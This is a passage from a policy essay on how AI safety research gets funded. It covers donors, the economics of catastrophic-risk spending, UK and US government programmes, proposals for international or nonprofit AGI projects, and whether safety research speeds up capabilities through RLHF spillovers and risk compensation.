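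These studies don't cover companies, which have a more direct reason to let donors pay. Without close rivals, the developer in the earlier example would have paid for the $10 million project itself. If a donor pays first, no extra research gets done, and the developer has $10 million more to spend on a stronger model. In a race, the developer would have refused, so the donor's money buys research that wouldn't otherwise exist. Donors should therefore look for work that developers won't fund, though this is hard to identify because a company that would have paid has an incentive not to say so.

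### What small donors can do that large ones can't

A large funder short of staff has trouble making small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations, specialises in them. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, it funds career changers, early-stage researchers outside the big developers, and "weirder" projects. The fund estimates that $1 million buys about ten years of one person's work. Resolution doesn't plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, so it will depend on others to train the people it later hires.

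Small donors can also help a group stay independent. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. If such a group has $300,000 from other donors, it can accept only about $300,000 from Coefficient Giving, and each additional $1,000 from someone else lets it accept roughly $1,000 more from Coefficient Giving. Donations have this matching effect only while Coefficient Giving is willing to give more than the group will take.

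A donor's identity can matter as much as the size of the donation, especially in politics. A group that lobbies in Brussels benefits from having recognisably European donors, and a conservative group benefits from having conservative ones. Small donors are also well placed to fund critics of Coefficient Giving, since few critics would want to apply to it for money.

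## The case for funding safety research with taxes

When everyone would rather let others pay for a public good, the standard remedy is to make everyone pay. In the earlier example of ten developers and a project that cost 10, a government could tax each developer 1 to fund the research, and no developer could opt out. It could also tax the wider public, which would get most of the benefit from avoiding a disaster.

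Tax funding works less well between countries than within one. A country that spends nothing can still read what foreign researchers publish, so governments, like companies, are tempted to let others pay. Each government also has to decide how much to spend, with no market price to guide it.

### What a smaller chance of disaster is worth

When American agencies weigh a new safety rule, they already value each life it would save at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not what anyone would sell their life for. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

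The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this $10 million figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). If AI gives each person a 1% chance of dying, removing that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than America's annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If people spread the cost over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, Jones estimates that they would pay 5% to 10% of their income each year.

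The $100,000 is the most anyone should pay, and only if the money removes the whole risk. Removing a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000. Jones compares these sums with the nearly 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly through lost economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, without relying on concern for people who haven't been born yet. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have often defended this spending by pointing to the huge number of people who might live later. Shulman and Thornley object that that reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so a democratic government can't base its policy on it.

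### Jones's model and its range of answers

Jones then asks how much to spend when the money only partly works. The model has a typical person who divides income between consumption and lowering a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. The best choice satisfies this rule:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

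Effectiveness changes as spending grows, so the full model needs a formula for it. With Jones's main assumptions, the formula amounts to this:

remaining risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^g)

Here g is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Half of the 1% risk remains however much people spend. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the rest, which lowers the risk to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. With these assumptions, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

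| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| The danger arrives in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

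More effective spending can lower the total, as in the sixth row, because reducing the risk takes less money. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simple version of the argument. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, the reduction is worth only $33,000 a person.

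The mismatch seems to come from the units in Jones's March 2025 draft. People in the model give up consumption for ten years, but Jones values their remaining lives at 180 times one year's consumption. Relative to ten years' consumption, the figure should be 18. With that change, the best choice under the main assumptions is to spend nothing. The random runs need the same correction.

A higher risk would make the best level of spending large again. Risk and the value of life enter the rule only when multiplied together, so a risk ten times as high cancels out the correction. The best choice is then 15.8% of GDP if the risk is 10%, and 8.3% if it is 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Very large spending could therefore still be right if the danger is that high and arrives within a decade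 or so, but a 1% risk doesn't justify it.

### The assumption that matters most

The best amount to spend depends most on how much risk a dollar removes, with or without the correction. Agencies publish values for a life and researchers have answered surveys about the risk, but nobody has measured how well the spending works. Jones chose a round number for this and tried a wide range around it. Even in the uncorrected model, the best amount to spend falls to zero if money is a fifth as effective as he assumed.

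Growiec and Prettner (2025) get a large number in *The Economics of p(doom)* because they leave this question out. In their model, a 1% risk justifies giving up at least 10% of consumption every year. They compare a world that faces the risk with one that has paid to remove it completely, so their figure is a ceiling, like Jones's $100,000.

The same arithmetic can test a more realistic budget. Counting only the roughly 340 million Americans, at $10 million a life, a $1 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 3.4 million. Jones's main assumptions imply that $1 billion lowers it by about one in 8 million, which isn't enough. But Jones's formula describes spending on the scale of whole economies. If a small field still has cheap and useful work to do, the first billion should achieve much more than that, and a government could reasonably spend billions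 without accepting the case for trillions.

### What Britain funds

Governments spend far less than these sums. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, while the first round of the British-led Alignment Project awarded a little over £27 million.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in 2025. It received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 grants. According to *The Alignment Project*, the institute has funded more than 60 projects with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and can also provide computing resources and advice from its alignment researchers.

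OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth. The Canadian and Australian governments are also backers, which eases the problem of countries leaving the work to one another. Canada's share is small, though. A programme that the research organisation CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute put $1 million into four projects, each of which gets up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

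In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute to spend on testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, Manifund reports.

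Britain's other large programme is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs risky research. It originally aimed to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. A "gatekeeper" AI would help people describe a system such as an electricity grid, state what must never happen to it, and prove that a proposed way of running it stays within those limits.

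ARIA planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop the machine learning for this. It called off the selection in late 2025, when applications were about to close. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities he had meant to pay for. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough.

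According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write software and a proof that it does what it should, and on using those tools to defend against cyberattacks. This should help if AI makes attacks on power and water systems easier. It is less useful for working out how to make an AGI pursue the goals people intend, although Dalrymple also wants the tools to help people oversee research done by AI. He hopes AI companies will use the tools to train models that reason better, so British taxpayers may also be paying to make AI more capable.

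### What the United States funds

The American AI Forge programme came out of the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, runs it with the National Science Foundation and the federal centre for AI standards. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme with a version of the public-good argument. It argues that many AI problems that matter for national security get too little attention because they have no immediate commercial use.

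The programme covers interpretability, control of AI systems, resistance to attack, and ways to check whether a system is trustworthy. Several of its questions are close to those that AGI safety researchers ask. They include how to control AI that does research and development by itself and how to verify scientific results from AI that knows more than human experts, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

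DARPA chose the original topics after a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. Universities lead the projects, which last up to a year. DARPA at first described awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, and the latest round offers about $1.5 million each. The companies sit on the forum that picks and manages the research. This should make them more likely to use the results, but it also gives them a say in which of their weaknesses the universities study.

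An army wants AI that follows orders under attack, and much of the research needed for that would also help keep an AGI under human control. But an army has less reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. The British government also has a practical purpose. At the launch of the Alignment Project, it said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and keep Britain competitive.

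### Public companies that build only safeguards

Governments could also create new organisations to do the work. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for government-funded companies that would never build AGI. They would make isolated environments for testing it, automatic shut-off systems, and tools for understanding its reasoning. They would also have the power to audit developers, order changes and block unsafe releases. A charter would protect them from day-to-day politics, much as the law protects a central bank.

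A safeguard company with legal powers could demand access to the newest models. It could also make developers use its results, which neither Resolution nor a professor with an AI Forge award can do.

The proposal lists three difficulties: developers would compete for the same scarce staff, safety research overlaps with work that makes AI more capable, and rival governments may not trust one another's companies. A further problem is that a company that designs a shut-off system and also certifies AI systems as safe would be judging its own product. It might be slow to admit that its system had failed, or to approve a developer's better one. Governments could avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate bodies, as they usually do with building something and inspecting it.

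The proposal's timetable was also optimistic. It called for national companies by 2026, an international network by 2028, and compulsory certification worldwide by 2030.

### A levy on developers

Some of the money could come from AI developers rather than from taxpayers generally. Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. Jones doesn't say how high the tax should be, but at Anthropic's estimated rate of spending on computing and infrastructure, a 1% levy would raise about $400 million a year from that company alone, more than ten times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

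A levy, like a law that requires safety work, applies to rivals too, so no developer falls behind by paying. The companies provide the money but don't choose the researchers, as long as the law sends it to an independent body. A tax on chips also makes developers bear a little of the risk they create for everyone else, although 1% is far too low to slow them down much.

Developers could avoid the levy by moving their computing to a country without one. A 1% charge probably wouldn't justify building a data centre abroad, but a 20% charge might. A finance ministry may also want to keep the revenue for hospitals or roads. If it does fund safety research, the research budget will depend on AI companies continuing to grow. Developers would probably ask to deduct their own safety research from the bill, but a deduction would give them a reason to label as much ordinary product testing "safety"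 as the tax office would accept.

### Budgets that change and money that arrives late

A common objection to public funding is that governments change their minds. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote in *Our priority research areas*, a page for applicants to the Alignment Project, that it expected to reopen applications that summer. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants. A researcher who had turned down a job at a developer to apply for the second round would probably be unable to apply that year.

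Donors can be just as unreliable, as the FTX collapse showed. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing, and a new fund has replaced it. Changing plans can also be the right decision. If Dalrymple was right about commercial models, ARIA would have wasted much of its £18 million by sticking to the original plan.

AI Forge's slowness is harder to excuse. By late August 2026, 13 months after the AI Action Plan, it had 129 participating institutions and no active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. In those 13 months, DARPA and its partners held a workshop, wrote a report, asked universities what they could offer, and set up a forum to run the programme. Each university had to send a single response approved by a senior official, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. By comparison, Coefficient Giving took six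 weeks to agree a grant to Resolution worth more than 100 AI Forge awards combined.

Some of this delay comes from trying to be fair. Because the money belongs to the public, officials are supposed to give every qualified university a chance and be able to explain their choices, while a donor can call someone he trusts. But governments can move faster if the law gives officials enough freedom. At ARIA, Dalrymple mentioned his doubts about the £18 million award to two colleagues, one of them asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed during a call. Few public agencies could cancel a grant that quickly, though cancelling one quickly is easier than awarding one.

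### Old work under a new label

Some alignment researchers think government funding would be worse than no new funding. Suppose a government announced $100 billion a year for alignment. Thousands of researchers would describe what they already do as alignment research, though most of it would be useless for alignment. They would soon make up most of the field, and they would review one another's papers, train newcomers, and advise the officials who award the next grants. Good researchers could still get money, but they would struggle to find one another, and outsiders couldn't tell whom to trust.

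The critics accept that cancer research makes progress despite problems like this, because clinical trials eventually show which drugs work. Without such a test, weak alignment work could survive much longer. The critics also think that today's donors understand the problem well enough to pick some of the useful projects, while a politician would have to rely on whoever the field regards as an expert.

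Other researchers have answered that machine learning grew into a huge field with a great deal of public money and still made rapid progress. Its leading conferences reject about three-quarters of the papers they receive. France gives many mathematicians permanent, publicly funded jobs and is among the most successful countries in pure mathematics. These researchers also doubt that donors examine applicants much more closely than officials do, since many grantmakers judge them by superficial signs of quality.

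The comparisons help less than they seem to. A machine learning researcher can test whether a new method scores better, and a mathematician can check a proof. Some safety research allows similar checks, including much of interpretability and experiments on controlling today's models. The critics reply that nobody can test for the most dangerous failures in advance, and that a large public programme would increasingly favour whatever is easy to measure. That worry seems fair for AI Forge, where a one-year project has to produce something its funders can judge.

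But the objection is mainly about how fast the money arrives and who chooses the projects. A private donor who gave away $100 billion in a year would attract the same relabelled work. At the Long-Term Future Fund's estimate of $100,000 for a year of one person's work, even 1% of American GDP would pay for 2.9 million researchers, and nobody could find that many good ones. The danger is much smaller at the Alignment Project's size. It received more than 13 applications for each of its first 60 grants, so it had enough applications to turn down relabelled work if its reviewers could recognise it.

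Keeping such reviewers may be the harder problem. The AI Security Institute has already lost Geoffrey Irving and other alignment researchers to Resolution. A government that wants to spend more on alignment will have to compete with donors and developers for people who can judge applications well.

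## The case for a public or charitable project that builds AGI itself

Safety research only helps if developers use it, and a developer that fears falling behind its rivals may decide not to. Paying outsiders to do more research doesn't change that. Some people therefore want AGI to be built by an organisation that has no shareholders and nothing to lose by waiting until its system is safe. In September 2026, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the leading companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe but say they are locked in a race.

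### A few billion dollars from donors

A 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked why donors don't simply raise a few billion dollars and build safe AGI themselves.

A few billion dollars no longer pays for much AGI development. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, $3 billion would last about four weeks. Donors could give more now than in 2022. Alexander Berger thinks people with new AI fortunes might give away $40 billion a year. That would match Anthropic's rate of spending, but only if all of it went to this one project and Anthropic's computing bill stopped growing.

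Even with enough money, the donors' project would probably finish after its rivals. Nobody knows how to build a safe AGI, so the project would have to spend time on research that its rivals could skip. This is one reason the more detailed proposals mostly turn to governments, which can raise taxes and also order the rivals to stop.

### Projects owned by governments

A "CERN for AI" would be an AGI project that several governments pay for and run together, like the European physics laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the idea in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), though he prefers a different plan. The members could be a group of Western allies or most of the world. Bostrom thinks other great powers might accept this more readily than a purely American project, but he also thinks it would be slow to set up. It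 would also struggle to keep secrets, because unlike a physics laboratory that can publish what it finds, it would have to stop its own international staff from stealing a model that wasn't yet safe to release. And companies could carry on building AGI unless governments separately agreed to stop them.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty under which member states would support one highly secure facility, the only place in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing. It suggests a limit of 10^24 calculations, based on the models of 2023. Members would make cloud companies refuse larger jobs, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke its rules.

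MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and redesign them so that people could understand and limit what they do. It would build something more capable only after proving the current design safe. If it couldn't prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough, which a company in a race would find hard to do. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, for instance for medical research, and all members would share them.

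Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this, although they imagine the United States and a few other countries banning large training runs at home first. They concede that a computing limit gets weaker as algorithms improve, because a dangerous model may then need less computing than the limit allows. They propose to keep lowering the limit, which would gradually ban training runs that used to be legal.

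*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes starting with fewer countries and goes into more detail about who would control what. Forethought published the plan as unfinished work, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, a group of governments that built a satellite communications network. Intelsat's members held shares, had votes roughly in proportion to their investment, and earned a return.

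The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive 10%. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only governments could vote.

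Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Choosing the model's goals, deploying it, or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would take two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these three decisions, because everyone else together would fall short of two-thirds.

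The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would have to pay at least $520 billion for a run of that size, or about 1.8% of its annual GDP. This design could end much of the competition between developers, but a contractor that earns money from bigger models would still have a reason to call them safe.

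Forethought thinks the United States might join an international project to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also press it to join by threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. American leaders would probably be more willing to join if they believed AI could leap far ahead within a year, but Forethought thinks they are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet.

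### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal with more than 15 researchers, in June 2025 without waiting for a treaty. Its first donors included Jaan Tallinn and the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, according to LawZero (2025). It had raised $30 million by its launch and more than $35 million by August, when the Gates Foundation became a donor (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*).

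In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero much more money, "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing in Canada. Even the full amount, a little over US$200 million, would cover only about two days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure.

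LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system that would learn how the world works and answer questions truthfully, showing its reasoning. Developers increasingly sell agents, which instead pursue goals by taking actions. Scientist AI could be used to monitor other companies' agents, which would make LawZero a supplier of safeguards more than a competitor. Before an agent changed a hospital's records, for example, Scientist AI might estimate the chance of harm and block the change if that chance was too high.

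Bengio now thinks the same honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of an interview with him. If he is right, LawZero could eventually build an AGI. The summary also reports that critics doubt the approach would work so well in practice and worry that it will arrive too late, because the leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match.

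It is unclear whether LawZero can stay independent. At its launch it said that being a nonprofit would insulate it from "market and government pressures", but now that it has government money, its website mentions only market pressures. Even without pressure from investors, scientists at a public project could easily convince themselves that the risks are small. In an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio admits that for a long time he played down the risks of AI so that he could keep doing work he loved.

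The four designs differ most in how they treat rivals.

| Design | Owner | Who pays | Members | Who may use the model | Are rivals allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Several governments jointly | Those governments | Western allies, or most of the world | Left open | Yes, unless a separate treaty bans them |
| MAGIC | The countries that sign the treaty | Member states | Open to every country | Members share the benefits; few people see the research | No, above a computing limit |
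| Forethought's project | Shareholders, with 52% for the United States | Members, in proportion to their shares | Nine founders; others may buy in | Other countries that stop frontier training get cheap, restricted access | No; members cut AI trade with countries that carry on |
| LawZero | Nobody; it is a nonprofit | Donors, Canada and Germany | None | Meant to benefit everyone, partly by monitoring other developers' agents | Yes |

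### Keeping the companies and selling shares to everyone

Bostrom's own plan, open global investment, would leave AGI development to companies but spread their ownership. Developers would sell shares to people, pension funds and governments worldwide, including in rival countries. The host government, presumably the United States, would regulate the developers and promise not to seize them. To make that promise more believable, a company could put some of its data centres abroad. It could also program its American ones to run only while enough foreign governments kept sending coded approval.

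Bostrom argues that company law already exists and is well tested, so nobody would have to negotiate a treaty or trust a new institution. Private investors would supply most of the money. A country that owned part of the leading developer would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it whatever the risk, and wealthy people everywhere would have a reason to defend it from seizure. Both the company and the government could block a dangerous system, whereas in a government project only the government could. The plan is also close to how things already work, and became closer when Anthropic went public.

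Bostrom also claims that shares would be fairer than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. If they alone owned an AGI project, and owned it equally, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom roughly estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92.

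Forethought's project does better than either on this measure. If people benefit equally from their own country's stake and nearly every country qualifies for the reserved 10%, the coefficient is roughly 0.6 to 0.85. It is near the bottom of that range if people around the world buy the 23% on offer, and near the top if a few rich investors do. So Bostrom's fairness argument counts against a purely American project but not against this international one.

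Votes could be distributed much less equally than shares. In Bostrom's example, a company might give its founders shares that carry 1,000 votes each, while all other shares carry one. If the founders held 1% of all shares, they would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only an illustration and that votes should ideally be spread widely.

Open investment also does little about the incentives that made people want a public project. Bostrom expects the companies to be driven largely by profit, and if there are several, they will still race. In another version of the plan, the government would help one company buy up its rivals or hold them back. That would reduce racing but give a single company control of AGI. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions.

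Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the dangers of AI, objects that Bostrom's plan rewards people who took risks with everyone else's lives. Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he didn't want to encourage another AI developer, and the company was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public. Under the plan, founders and early investors would keep their gains and perhaps a lasting say over the future, while people who stayed out on principle would get nothing. Dai thinks this is unfair and a bad incentive for anyone deciding whether to start the next risky company.

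Bostrom replied that the economy doesn't usually reward people according to how they affect the risk of extinction, and that governments should be reluctant to take wealth from people who followed the existing rules. Governments could still tax the winners, for instance an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP. That tax wouldn't apply to Anthropic's founders, who each held shares worth about $20 billion on average at the offering price. A lower threshold would include them, although Bostrom rules out rates close to 100%.

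The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares partly answers Dai's complaint about wealth. It does less to limit their influence, because they can decide where the money goes. Forethought's project has a milder version of the same problem, since it would pay existing developers to do the work.

### Whether one more project would speed up the race

A new AGI project, however well-meaning, might make existing developers hurry. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of the next one. It could spend five months on extra safety tests and still finish first. If a charity then gets within two months of the leader, the company has to keep those tests under two months to stay ahead. The charity may be more careful than other rivals, but the company's investors probably won't care who beats them. OpenAI also began as a charity, and it is now one of a few leading developers.

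How much another project would affect the race depends on how close the race already is. If several developers are within weeks of each other, adding one more changes little. LawZero is far too small now to threaten anyone's lead, but its small budget is also why critics fear it will be too late. A project with enough money to catch up would compete with existing developers for chips and researchers.

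MAGIC's discoveries could also help rivals. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that it might learn how to get the same abilities from smaller models, and that anyone who applied that method to the largest models could make them much more powerful. They therefore propose that MAGIC check its research carefully before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

The proposers mainly reply that their project would replace the race instead of joining it. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper on MAGIC, argues that a worldwide limit on computing would let the consortium do its research without a race. Forethought admits that its proposed project's larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but the author would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control over development, including the ability to stop and start it.

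That trade is good only if the ban on rivals holds. If it fails, the project will have brought AGI closer without ending the race. The original Intelsat never had a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival system called Intersputnik. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not accept that. China would have to give up its own frontier models and rely on a project in which Washington made most of the decisions. A project run by the United Nations might be easier for China to accept, but Forethought thinks it would be harder to set up and would concede more to authoritarian governments.

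Bostrom thought in 2025 that the United States and China were a long way from giving up their own efforts for a joint one. He adds that if governments ever became willing to ban rivals to a joint project, they might do the same for a company with shareholders worldwide. A ban could therefore achieve much of what a public project is meant to achieve. But countries may not accept a ban unless they get something in return, such as a share in a joint project.

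### Power in the hands of one project

If the ban did hold, whoever ran the only AGI project could use its system for surveillance, propaganda or war, and nobody else would have anything comparable. This is one of Forethought's main worries about an international project, but it argues that a group of democracies is safer than one country acting alone, because each member would fear the others and insist on limits. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would also split the encrypted weights among the founders, so using them would require the consent of two-thirds.

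These measures mainly protect the other founders from the United States. They would protect the rest of the world much less if the founders agreed. The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people but would hold 67% of the shares, just enough to pass any decision by themselves. Forethought's author calls the membership unjust to most people but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything.

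MAGIC would admit more countries, but its secrecy would make it harder to oversee. *Taking control* promises "democratic oversight", while Hausenloy and colleagues would have staff work in separate groups and face prison for revealing classified information. They point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that a huge project can keep its secrets. Bostrom treats the same history as a warning. Only a few leaders in Congress knew the project existed, and Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Member governments would need inspectors inside MAGIC who could report to elected politicians, but each additional person who knew the secrets would make them harder to keep.

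## The case that more research money will not make AI safer

Some critics doubt that more money for safety research will make AI safer. They argue that the research helps developers build and sell stronger models, that developers use any gain in safety to go faster, and that nobody is required to use the results. Many would rather spend the money on efforts to regulate AI or slow it down.

### Safety research that helps sell AI

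A company can't easily sell a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults its customers. Research that fixes those faults makes the chatbot safer, but it also gives the company a product whose sales help pay for a more capable model. Safety research has a capability spillover when it also makes AI more powerful or easier to sell. If spillovers bring AGI closer, researchers have less time to solve the harder safety problems.

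The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of a model's answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano began working on this at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit. He expected the method to run into trouble once AI did things that people couldn't judge, and he wanted a working version so that researchers could study its failures and build something better. Debate, which Resolution now studies, builds on RLHF.

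OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in late 2022. Christiano defended the research soon afterwards in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A critic replied that ChatGPT alone had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that most of this effect came from RLHF because it was the only big difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3.

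Christiano thought a model trained on good examples of dialogue would have had much the same effect. In his view, ChatGPT became popular because OpenAI had made it easy to use and because most people hadn't noticed how good these models had become. He also thought developers would have adopted RLHF sooner or later.

The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano estimated that an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole ChatGPT release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion did three to five times as much harm as other AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

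The critic then got some new evidence from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. One observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that guess was right, RLHF mattered more to sales than Christiano thought.

If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did less harm but also less good. He answered that having a method sooner still matters, which seems right. Losing a few weeks matters little if early RLHF taught researchers something useful about alignment. Some critics believe it taught them nothing about the hard problems, in which case the lost weeks brought no benefit.

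Some research improves safety and performance together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that models that reason step by step in writing perform better and are easier to oversee. Developers are also more likely to adopt a safe design if researchers can reduce the loss in performance that comes with it. So a donor who refused to fund any safety research that also improves performance would rule out much of the work that developers are most likely to use.

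Donors can still be selective. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good. Spillovers therefore give donors another reason to leave commercially useful research to developers.

### Using a safety gain to go faster

Suppose a developer's chance of causing a disaster on the way to AGI rises by 5 percentage points for each model it releases per year, because faster releases leave less time for testing. It releases two a year, so the risk is 10%. Outside researchers then invent a better test that halves the increase per model to 2.5 points. If the developer still releases two models a year, the risk falls to 5%.

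But the developer had already decided that going faster was worth some danger, and the same speed is now less dangerous. If it doubles its pace to four models a year, the risk returns to 10% and AGI arrives sooner. At three models a year, the risk would be 7.5%, so the research would still have done some good. At five, it would be 12.5%, higher than before the research.

Economists call this risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* works out when a single developer with no rivals would do the same. In its simplest version, the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S), where C is how capable an AI the developer deploys and S is how much safety work other people have done. The developer chooses C to maximise this:

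e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The second term is the developer's payoff if there is no disaster. A disaster counts as zero, and k is the value the developer places on life without AI. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is smaller than k. If k is zero, the developer sets C equal to S, so the chance of avoiding disaster stays at about 37% however much safety work others do. If k is positive, as it would be for most people, extra safety work can make a disaster more likely.

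Early aircraft show how making a technology safer can lead to more accidents. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying recklessly.

The table shows both effects with k set at 1. In the last column, the developer gains nothing from raising C above 3.

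| Safety work by others (S) | Chance of avoiding disaster, no limit on useful capability | Chance of avoiding disaster, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 39% | 83% |

AI developers still seem far from any such limit, since they keep spending heavily on more capable systems. That makes risk compensation a reasonable worry. But this model has only one developer, which does no safety work of its own, and the results depend heavily on what that developer wants.

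### What happens when developers compete

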